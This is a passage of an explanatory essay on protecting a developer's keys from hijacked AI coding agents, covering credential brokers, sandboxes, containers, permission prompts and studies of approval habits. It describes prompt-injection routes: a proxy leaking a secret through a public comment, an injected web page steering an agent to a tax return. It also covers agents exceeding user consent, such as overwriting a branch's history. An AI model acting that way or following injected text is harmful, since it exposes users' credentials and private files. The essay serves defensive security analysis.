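If a hijacked agent prints its environment, it reveals only the placeholder. NVIDIA's *How do I keep an AI coding agent from leaking my API keys* describes similar protection for model keys in the company's OpenShell.

A broker controls who holds the token, but the agent can still do whatever the token permits. If Ana's token can delete repositories, a hijacked agent can send GitHub a request to delete them, and the proxy will add the token. A stolen token carries the same permissions. When Daytona (2026), a sandbox provider, fixed a flaw that exposed credentials inside its sandboxes, it warned that a stolen credential had all the permissions of the account that launched the sandbox. Its use would have looked like ordinary activity in the company's logs.

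Docker also has an experimental option for credentials that don't fit in a header, in which the proxy replaces the placeholder wherever it appears in a request to an approved address. As described, this would let a hijacked agent publish the secret by posting a public comment containing the placeholder, which the proxy would replace with the real value. Replacing the placeholder only in the authentication header avoids this problem.

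Some credentials bypass the broker. With third-party agents, a web login inside the sandbox stores the real token there. SSH keys follow the earlier pattern, in which a process can use a key without holding it. If Ana has an ssh-agent running, Docker forwards it into the sandbox, where any process can request signatures but none can copy the key. The network policy still limits where those processes can connect. The second account, `ana-agent`, was stricter about SSH keys because the kernel blocked its access to Ana's ssh-agent socket.

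Isolating an agent does not restrict where a broker may send its credentials. In a notice reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), Docker acknowledges that Docker Sandboxes recorded the destinations users had approved but did not enforce them for third-party add-ons. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) dates the fix to 30 November.

A broker on Ana's own machine also has to store the real secrets. Varlock's *Docker Sandboxes* notes that in local development they stay on the same machine as before. Docker keeps them in the operating system's password store, or in a file with restrictive permissions on a Linux machine that has no such store. It recommends the store because it "mediates access per application". That describes the macOS keychain fairly well, but GNOME Keyring gives secrets to any unconfined program in the session once Ana has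 logged in. The game may not need to search for the GitHub token, because it runs outside the sandbox with UID 1000 and can run the broker's own command, `gh auth token`, and read the output.

To keep the token from the game as well, Ana would have to delete her own copy and run the broker on another machine or under an account whose files her everyday programs cannot read. The game could then use the token only by sending requests that the broker accepted.

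## Can development tools work when confined?

All these protections are practical only if Ana can still write software with them in place. Defenders of the user account argue that programming depends on tools that start other tools and read files the user never picked in a file dialog, so a sandbox will either break the work or need so many exceptions that it protects nothing. This is the argument from free composition in its most plausible case. Advocates of isolation answer that most of this access is predictable, because a project needs its own files, a compiler, some libraries and perhaps a credential or two, which somebody can list in advance.

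### One build

Suppose Ana writes a small program in C that prints address labels for her shop. She opens the project's folder in her editor, presses "Build", and then pushes her changes to GitHub.

| Program | What it reads | What determines the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Editor | The project folder | Ana, in a dialog |
| Compiler, which the editor starts | `label.c` and header files, which describe the functions in a library | Lines in `label.c`, and further lines in the headers themselves |
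| Linker, which the compiler starts | Library files, mostly in system directories | The build settings and the libraries' own requirements |
| Git, which the editor starts | The repository and `~/.gitconfig` | Fixed names that git always looks for |
| Ssh, which git starts | Her private key, or ssh-agent's socket | The address she pushes to and her ssh settings |

Ana chose one folder. The compiler discovered which other files it needed as it ran, because each header can include others. A portal like Flatpak's could give the editor access to her folder, but the build would stop at the first header outside it. Polaris had the same problem with spreadsheets that referred to other spreadsheets.

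Asking the developer about each file would be impractical. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a system that checks a coding agent's system calls, the requests its programs make to the kernel, and an average task needed 28,167 decisions. But most of the requests were harmless reads of the project or of installed software, and 60 rules written in advance settled 96.7% of the decisions.

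Ana's key is harder to provide safely, because a sandbox around the editor also covers every process the editor starts. If ssh can open the key there, so can the compiler and a coding agent in the editor's terminal. Ssh-agent avoids this, but only because ssh needs just a signature. The same approach wouldn't work for a compiler, which needs the contents of the files it reads.

### A file for the compiler but not for the agent

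*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes using Claude Code to work on a program that simulates fluid flow. Some of the program's modules can contain a research group's unpublished models, or models licensed on condition that the group does not pass on the algorithms. The compiler has to read these files to build the program, but the agent must not, because whatever it reads goes into a transcript that leaves the machine. Roy accepts that the agent will see the compiled program and ordinary error messages, which may quote a line of the protected code.

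He considered what an ordinary user could deploy without administrator rights on the host and without changing the harness. He listed fifteen ways the contents of a protected file could reach the model, and worked out which mechanisms in his own setup would block each one.

| Mechanism | What its rules can refer to | Routes it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Container around the agent | A user account and the directories inside the container | 0 of 15 |
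| The harness's permission rules | The text of a command, or a path | 3 of 15 |
| The harness's sandbox | A path | 9 of 15 |
| Written instructions to the agent | The purpose of a read | 0 of 15, because nothing enforces them |

The permission rules and the sandbox overlap on two of the routes they block, which leaves five routes that neither blocks. On those five, a program that the rules already allow reads the file for the agent.

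Roy ran only two of the fifteen, against decoy files, and the harness blocked both. The other verdicts come from the vendor's documentation, how shells work and his own reasoning, and nobody else checked them. They describe what the rules in one deployment can express and don't measure how often an attack would succeed. The central result doesn't depend on the exact counts. The compiler runs under the same account as the agent, in the same container, as a child of the agent's shell. None of the three mechanisms that enforce anything can identify which program is reading.

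More powerful mechanisms can treat the compiler and the agent differently. SELinux, a security module for Linux, can move a process into a different security domain when it starts a particular program, so an administrator could let the compiler open files that are closed to the agent. Roy also examined a 2026 research system that applies rules to an agent's whole process tree. The build fails if the compiler inherits the agent's restrictions, but if the rules exempt the compiler, the agent can run it and read what it prints. A complete solution would therefore also have to limit what the compiler returns to the agent, which rules about opening files cannot do.

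Roy's best approximation is a broker that runs under a second user account. The account holds the protected files and a build recipe that the agent can't edit. The agent names a revision of its code, the broker builds it, and the agent receives a filtered reply. A reply of only "pass" or "fail" omits the error messages the agent needs to correct its work, but including them reveals some protected lines. Someone other than the agent also has to maintain the recipe. Roy thinks the broker suits protected files that rarely change, but defeats the purpose of having an agent when those files are under development.

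His setup was tolerable to work with. Over seven weeks he counted 64 refused commands, of which only four concerned a protected file, and none of the 64 blocked ordinary work on those files. But the rules were clumsy. In 54 cases the agent had chained several commands, and the harness refused the whole chain because one part was forbidden. The list of forbidden commands also grew from 14 rules to 586 in five weeks, although it protected the same two paths throughout.

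This is good evidence that a user can't separate the compiler's access from the agent's within a project. It is much weaker evidence that Ana can't hide her SSH key, because no compiler needs that key. The container blocked none of Roy's fifteen routes because his protected files were inside the project, which the container had to include. If Ana's container leaves out her home directory, and the agent's helper programs also run inside the container, neither the agent nor its helpers can read the key. She would still have Roy's problem with the file of database passwords in her project, because her tests have to read it and the agent starts the tests.

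### Editors that outgrew their sandboxes

Apple's store rules have forced the makers of several developer tools to try confinement. Panic, which made the website editor Coda, gave up in May 2014. MacStories' *Sandboxing Difficulties Mean Coda 2.5 Will Not Be Released on the Mac* quotes Panic calling Coda "something of a sandboxing worst-case scenario". Panic had spent months on the update, with considerable help from Apple, but kept finding parts of the program that the sandbox disrupted. It released Coda 2.5 outside the store. *Coda 2.5 Not Sandboxable, Leaves Mac App Store* (2014) partly blames Apple, which two and a half years after its original deadline had still not documented which programming interfaces worked in the sandbox.

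BBEdit, a long-established text and code editor, became a sandboxed application in February 2019 and returned to the Mac App Store that April after almost five years away, according to MacRumors' *BBEdit Returns to Mac App Store* (2019). An editor that searches whole folders can't work with the sandbox's default access, so BBEdit asks the user to enable "Sandbox Access" (MacRumors, 2019). If the user agrees, BBEdit saves a security-scoped bookmark for every volume on the Mac, including the one that holds Ana's `.ssh` directory.

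BBEdit is therefore a poor example of a developer tool that works when confined, because most users presumably agree, which gives it nearly the same reading access as before. Some developers still prefer to stay outside the sandbox. The maker of CodeFrog wrote in *Why can’t sandboxed mac app store apps have full disk access available*, a post on Apple's developer forum, that a version was ready for the Mac App Store, but wondered whether to sell it elsewhere, as Panic does with its editor Nova.

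The same problem affects editors packaged with Flatpak on Linux. Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's editor, has an unofficial Flatpak, according to the package's description on Ecosyste.ms. AlSadi (2019), in *my experience with running vs code (or any IDE) from flatpak*, tried to use the PHP interpreter already on his computer. The editor could find the interpreter because Flatpak had made it available inside the sandbox under `/run/host`, but PHP failed to start because a shared library it needed was not in the expected location inside the sandbox.

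A sandboxed editor can get its tools in two ways. The packager can supply them inside the sandbox, as a reply in *Flatpak VS Code doesn't see the go binary* recommends for Go, whose compiler comes as a Flatpak extension. Or the editor can run the computer's own tools outside the sandbox. A reply in *Permissions and Forced Sandboxing* confirms that the Visual Studio Code package already has permission to do this, though the user or the editor has to start the outside terminal explicitly. The user who reported the Go problem listed permissions to access his home directory, the host's files, ssh-agent and the service behind the GNOME Keyring. He may have added some of these himself while trying to fix the problem, but permission to run commands outside the sandbox makes the other permissions almost irrelevant.

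Flatpak's rules also make a narrow policy hard to write. According to Flatpak, the permissions in a manifest are static and can't contain variables, so a packager can't write a permission that covers only the project the user has open. Flatpak's guidelines also advise against giving an application access to the whole message bus "unless the application is a development tool".

As of late November 2026, the documentation for Linux packagers of Zed, a newer editor, states that the Flatpak integration "exits the sandbox on startup", after which the editor has the user's ordinary access. According to Zed, the editor doesn't work well with sandboxes because it is updated two or three times a week, it installs common developer tools automatically, its extensions can install more, and it connects to several online services. The Flathub version may differ in some details, since Zed lists it as community-maintained.

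Zed confines the commands that its coding agent runs. By default they can write only in the project and a temporary directory, and have no network access until the user approves it. They can't open Unix sockets either, so they can't reach Ana's ssh-agent. But they can read most of the filesystem, including her key if it is unencrypted on disk. Zed's *Sandboxing* adds that the sandbox doesn't cover the editor, its git client, its ordinary terminal or its language servers, which analyse code as the user types.

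These cases support the defenders' point that a single policy for a general-purpose editor has to suit every language and every user's files. The policies that packagers and vendors chose were too broad to protect a key. But the cases don't show that an individual project needs such broad access. Ana's label program needs a C compiler and an image library, and she could list both.

### Putting the whole environment in a container

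A development container is built around the project instead of the editor. Ana lists the tools and libraries the project uses, and a program such as Docker installs them in a container with a copy of the project. The container has its own system directories, so the compiler finds its headers and libraries in their usual places and nobody has to predict each file it will open.

Roy's simulation builds this way, and so do the benchmark tasks used to compare coding agents. The benchmark containers don't include a developer's home directory, yet agents in them routinely fix bugs and run tests. This refutes the strongest version of the defenders' claim, that development tools can't work unless they can read the user's files. But the benchmarks leave out some awkward parts of a job. The agent usually submits a patch or a set of files, and never has to fetch a private package with a company token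 or push to a protected branch as Ana.

Qubes OS does the same for the entire desktop. It runs programs in separate virtual machines, which it calls qubes, and displays their windows together on one screen. Ana could keep her games in one qube and her development tools in another. To use a file from one qube in another, she has to copy or move it across. This resembles WindowBox, but each qube has its own kernel and home directory, so a program in one can't even see the files in another.

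Compilers and debuggers run normally in a qube because it gives them an ordinary Linux system. The same-user rule still applies inside it, so an install script in Ana's development qube can read everything her editor can. Qubes has also traditionally let programs in a qube become root without a password, since its designers rely on the isolation between qubes. Ana can keep her keys in a separate qube with no network connection and have her development qube send it signing requests, much as with ssh-agent.

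Separate qubes take more work to administer. Ana has to decide which projects belong together, install tools for each qube, and have enough memory to run several systems at once. If she puts all her work in one qube for convenience, a malicious package in one project can read the source code of all the others.

### What confinement costs an agent

Two studies from 2026 measured how well coding agents worked under restrictions. Joos and Pradel gave an agent 85 tasks based on real bug reports, keeping the model and budget the same in each setup. In the full version of AgentBouncer, fixed rules decide most requests and a language model judges the rest, considering the task. In a second version, they switched off the judging model and refused every request the rules didn't cover.

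In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested twelve combinations of model and harness on 89 command-line tasks. They ran the agents as root, as an ordinary user, and under a strict policy that also limited network access to listed sites and made most of the filesystem read-only. The table uses the 82 tasks that they showed were still possible under the strict policy.

| Study | Restriction | Tasks solved without it | Tasks solved with it |
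|---|---|---|---|
| Joos and Pradel | Fixed rules, with a model judging other requests | 71.5% | 72.9% |
| Joos and Pradel | Fixed rules alone | 71.5% | 8.2% |
| Davidovich and colleagues | No root access | 72.5% | 66.9% |
| Davidovich and colleagues | No root access, limited network and writing | 72.5% | 65.1% |

Declared access performed very badly with the fixed rules alone, mainly because they did not let the agent write to the project. Any realistic policy would allow that. When the model decided instead, success changed by only about one task. The average task took 108 seconds instead of 60, and AgentBouncer caused only 0.25% of harmless tool calls to fail.

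Most of the loss in the other study came from removing root access. On Ana's laptop an agent already runs as an ordinary user, so the more relevant comparison is between the last two rows, where the stricter policy added 1.8 percentage points to the loss. That figure excludes tasks the policy rules out altogether, which were seven of the original 89. Across all 89 tasks, agents' average cost also rose by 16% to 167%, depending on the combination. In two tasks that Davidovich and colleagues examined closely, almost all the extra money went on workarounds, such as rebuilding a tool from source when the agent couldn't install it normally.

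Neither study tests what would protect Ana's key. The strict sandbox policy in *Permission Denied* put no limits on reading files, and about 90% of the operations it blocked were network requests. AgentBouncer does check reads, but by design it lets an agent read passwords and API keys as long as they don't reach an untrusted server. Most attacks that got past it involved steps that didn't look clearly harmful, such as reading a sensitive file and doing nothing else with it.

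AgentBouncer suggests that tools can tolerate some refused reads. In the runs with attacks, 79% of its mistaken refusals were for `/etc/passwd`, which commands such as `ls` read to display users' names. When the read failed, `ls` displayed numbers instead and carried on, but a compiler has no substitute for a header it can't open.

Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a Linux sandbox in which the kernel enforces a list of readable and writable directories. In preliminary tests, the sandbox added about 5 milliseconds to a program's startup and did not measurably slow a busy database. The slow part of AgentBouncer is the language model, which a fixed list of directories doesn't need.

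### The missing experiment

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to restrict reading and leave everything else alone. They could take developers' real projects, including ones with private packages and tests that need a database, and have people and agents work on them for several weeks under three policies:

- Programs can read everything the user can.
- Programs can read everything except known credential files, and use keys through ssh-agent or a broker.
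- Programs can read only the project, the installed tools and a declared list of other directories, again with a broker for credentials.

For each policy, the researchers would record how many tasks succeeded, how long they took and which reads the system refused. Microsoft's learning mode for its execution containers already produces a report of refusals. The most informative measure might be how often developers widened the policy and whether they eventually stopped. If the declared list stopped growing within a few days and the success rate stayed about the same, the advocates of isolation would be right that access can be declared. The defenders would be right that wide confinement is impractical for ordinary programming if developers kept adding directories until the list covered most of their home directories.

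The policy that hides only credential files should disrupt development tools very little, since hardly any of them open a private key themselves. Major disruption would be surprising, and it would be the best evidence yet for keeping the user account as the only boundary.

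## Do permission prompts express what users want?

Even if development tools can work with less access, selective protection and per-application confinement both require someone to decide what each program may access. Advocates of these approaches expect that decision to match what the user wants. Defenders of the user account as the security boundary expect people to click "OK" on permission prompts until nothing is protected.

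There are three ways to decide what a program may do. A prompt interrupts the user to ask whether a program may do something, as TCC does when Terminal first opens Documents. A file choice grants access through something the user was already doing, such as picking a drawing in Flatpak's file dialog. An advance policy is a set of rules that the developer who packages the program, a company's administrator or the user writes before the program runs.

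### Android's installation screen

In 2011, Android listed the permissions an application requested before installing it, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues tested this screen in *Android Permissions* (2012). They surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install applications on their own phones in a laboratory. In both studies, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory study, 42% didn't know the permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

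A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a specific occasion when they had cancelled an installation because of permissions. Felt and colleagues thought such an attentive minority might protect other users by writing reviews.

One of their quiz questions asked what the camera permission allowed. The researchers later discovered that every Android application could view and change the photo library without any permission. People who read a list of permissions naturally assume that a program can't reach anything not on the list. A Mac user who sees a dialog about her Documents folder could wrongly assume that programs also need permission to read `.ssh`.

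These figures predate Android's move to prompts that request its most sensitive permissions while an application is running. Such prompts give the user more context but interrupt her more often. Research on other security dialogs suggests that repetition can make them less effective. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites work on habituation, the tendency to pay less attention to a warning after seeing it many times.

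### How often developers approve an agent's requests

Coding agents can ask for permission hundreds of times in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Anthropic gives no sample size or period for either figure.

The 97% figure covers only requests that reached a person. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off.

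A high approval rate doesn't by itself show inattention. Let *h* be the share of requests that a user would refuse if she understood them fully, and *r* the share of those that she notices. If she never refuses a request by mistake, her approval rate is

1 − *hr*.

A user who approves 97% of requests might be catching every bad one, if 3% of requests deserve refusal, or only 13.6% of the bad ones, if 22% do. You can't tell which from the approval rate alone. Anthropic thinks that most prompts concern safe, routine commands.

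Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that they read some dialogs more closely than others. But the comparison is weak evidence about security decisions, because someone who rejects a plan may just prefer another way of doing the work.

Anthropic measured *r* directly in an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

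Habituation would produce that decline, although testers who clicked quickly may also have reached more prompts. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so developers might be more careful on their own machines. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its own product. But even if developers noticed three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half.

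Independent researchers have relied mainly on what developers say about themselves. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of the respondents, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The lowest share, 21%, said this about reading secrets and other sensitive files, and the highest, 36%, about using the internet or connected services. A hijacked agent would have to take both types of action to steal Ana's key.

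Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not significantly more careful about its actions. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little reason to expect that warning developers about the risks will stop careless approvals, though it doesn't show that knowing about the risks makes people careless.

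Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half of the 107 believed they read requests carefully. About a third said they skimmed them, a fifth approved by default, and a third admitted they had become less careful over time. The participants were volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

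### Prompts that don't contain the answer

Careful reading helps only if the prompt includes the relevant facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, which overlap slightly with the 80, the prompt had shown a command without its effect on the user's files. A user who approves a routine-looking command such as `python3 setup.py` allows everything in the script. If Ana's agent asks to run it, she can't tell from the prompt whether the script will open her key.

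One remedy is to prompt users only for unusual requests. Zhao's replay of recorded sessions suggests that this could remove most interruptions, but it doesn't show that people would read the remaining prompts more carefully.

Anthropic has instead assigned most permission decisions to another model. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its main individual and team plans have used auto mode by default, unless the user had already chosen another setting. In this mode, a classifier model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it flags as dangerous or outside what the user authorised. It blocked 89% of the commands in the experiment with testers.

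In an earlier test on 52 real cases of an agent going too far, the classifier missed 17%. In the cases it missed, it usually recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, it could wrongly treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic says that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

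Auto mode was also designed more to prevent damage than to stop the agent from reading files. In the version Anthropic first described, the agent's built-in tools for reading and searching files skipped the classifier because they can't modify anything. The classifier would block a shell command that searched for spare credentials, or an attempt to send a key to an unknown address. But if the agent had opened Ana's key with a built-in tool, the contents would already have gone to the model's vendor.

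### Consenting to an agent

Suppose Ana gives a photo editor access to her Pictures folder. She knows roughly what it will do there, and other users can warn her in reviews if it does something unexpected.

Now suppose she gives an agent access to Documents so that it can summarise a letter. The next week she asks it to compare insurance offers, and it reads a web page containing an injected instruction to find her tax return. The permission is the same, but what the agent reads depends on a task she hadn't thought of and a page she hadn't seen when she granted it. Other users' reviews couldn't have warned her, because nobody else's agent had received that combination of requests and text.

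*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) traces the difficulty to three properties of agents: they behave unpredictably, they can take an almost unlimited range of actions, and they can't reliably separate instructions from data. The paper surveys 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. Some of the proposals treat a past decision as permission for later cases, although the circumstances may have changed. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it.

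Read access is a particular problem because people consider it safe. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, yet 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. These preferences conflict for a file such as a private key, which is compromised as soon as the wrong program reads it. A developer reassured by the words "read-only" may therefore approve access she has said she would never give.

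### Choosing a folder for each task

Advocates of narrow permissions reply that Ana only has to decide whether she can accept the worst an agent could do with the access she gives it, not predict what it will do. If she gives it one folder, she can ask whether she would mind the agent reading and perhaps leaking everything inside. That question is much easier than judging a thousand commands, and the answer doesn't depend on how the model behaves. If the permission also expires when the task ends, a malicious web page that the agent reads next week can't exploit it.

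Developers seem to like such limits. In the same survey, 81.3% were more likely to grant a permission if its scope was clearly bounded, and 82.2% if the agent worked in an isolated environment. Several interviewees preferred to keep an agent within one file, folder or working directory. This shows that people are comfortable with bounded permissions, but not that they choose the right bounds. Ana, for example, may have forgotten that her project contains a file of database passwords.

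The reply also assumes that the system denies everything outside the folder, which TCC does not do for Ana's key.

Permissions in commercial agents don't always end with the task. Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, in May and June 2026. New sessions started without the folder permissions of earlier ones, but a reopened session kept its permissions, and the researchers found no way to withdraw them within the application.

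### Rules that users write themselves

Setting permission rules in advance spares the user repeated questions, and she might write better rules when she isn't in the middle of a task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

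One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and left the others, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant. The third group first set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Group | Participants | Average number of prompts | Excessive actions blocked |
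|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model reviewed the actions first | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Wrote rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who wrote rules saw fewer prompts than those who were asked about every action, but they blocked fewer excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions at a prompt. They approved two thirds of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group asked about every action. Yan can't explain the difference, partly because the rule-writers saw only the actions they had marked "ask". The gap between the rule-writers and the model-reviewed group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

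The rule about private information is the closest to Ana's problem. It covered two actions, reading bank transactions and reading private messages, and both were excessive. A "never" rule would have blocked both without disrupting any requested work, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it. They didn't know what would come up that day, so it was reasonable not to rule out access. The scenario was artificial, with broad categories and no real money or messages at risk, and developers might choose differently.

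Hardly any program except ssh needs to open a private SSH key, so a "never" rule for every other program should disrupt very little. If many people would still choose "ask", the rule will protect them only if the operating system or the agent's vendor makes it the default. Company administrators can already impose such a rule.

NVIDIA warns that frequent approvals lead to habituation, but it also wants agents to ask again for every exception to their isolation, because a single approval shouldn't cover many later actions. Agents can ask every time without causing habituation only if fixed rules decide nearly all other requests. Someone has to write those rules well, and the rules in the packages that Dunlap and colleagues tested were too strict about as often as they were too permissive.

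### What each way asks of Ana

| Way of deciding | What Ana has to do | What she has to know | When it protects her key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Answer each interruption | What the command and everything it starts will do | If she notices the danger and refuses |
| File choice | Choose what she wants to work on | What the file or folder contains | If she doesn't pick a folder that includes the key, and the system denies the rest |
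| Policy from a developer or administrator | Nothing, until it blocks her work | Whether she can trust its author | If the author thought of the key |
| Policy she writes herself | Set rules before starting | What her future tasks will need | If she chooses "never" |

For an ordinary application, Ana has the least to do when she grants access by choosing a file. This works less well for an agent, because it finds most of the files it needs as it works, so Ana can only choose the folder where it looks.

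None of the experiments described here compared choosing a file with either of the other methods. Yan compared prompts, model review and rules. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested four approval screens with 80 volunteers. The screens differed in how much they showed about the agent's earlier actions and their combined consequences, but all four asked the volunteer to approve or deny. Roesner and colleagues found that legitimate access usually follows from something the user does. People used Polaris at work without seeing security questions. Neither project tested whether those users granted less access than they would have by answering prompts.

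For coding agents, researchers could give three groups of developers the same tasks. One group would choose a folder at the start of each task, another would answer prompts along the way, and the third would work under an administrator's policy. The researchers could then count the files each group exposed that the task didn't need. They would also need to record how often people in the first group switched to a larger folder, since a developer who selects her whole home directory gives the agent any keys stored there without seeing a prompt.
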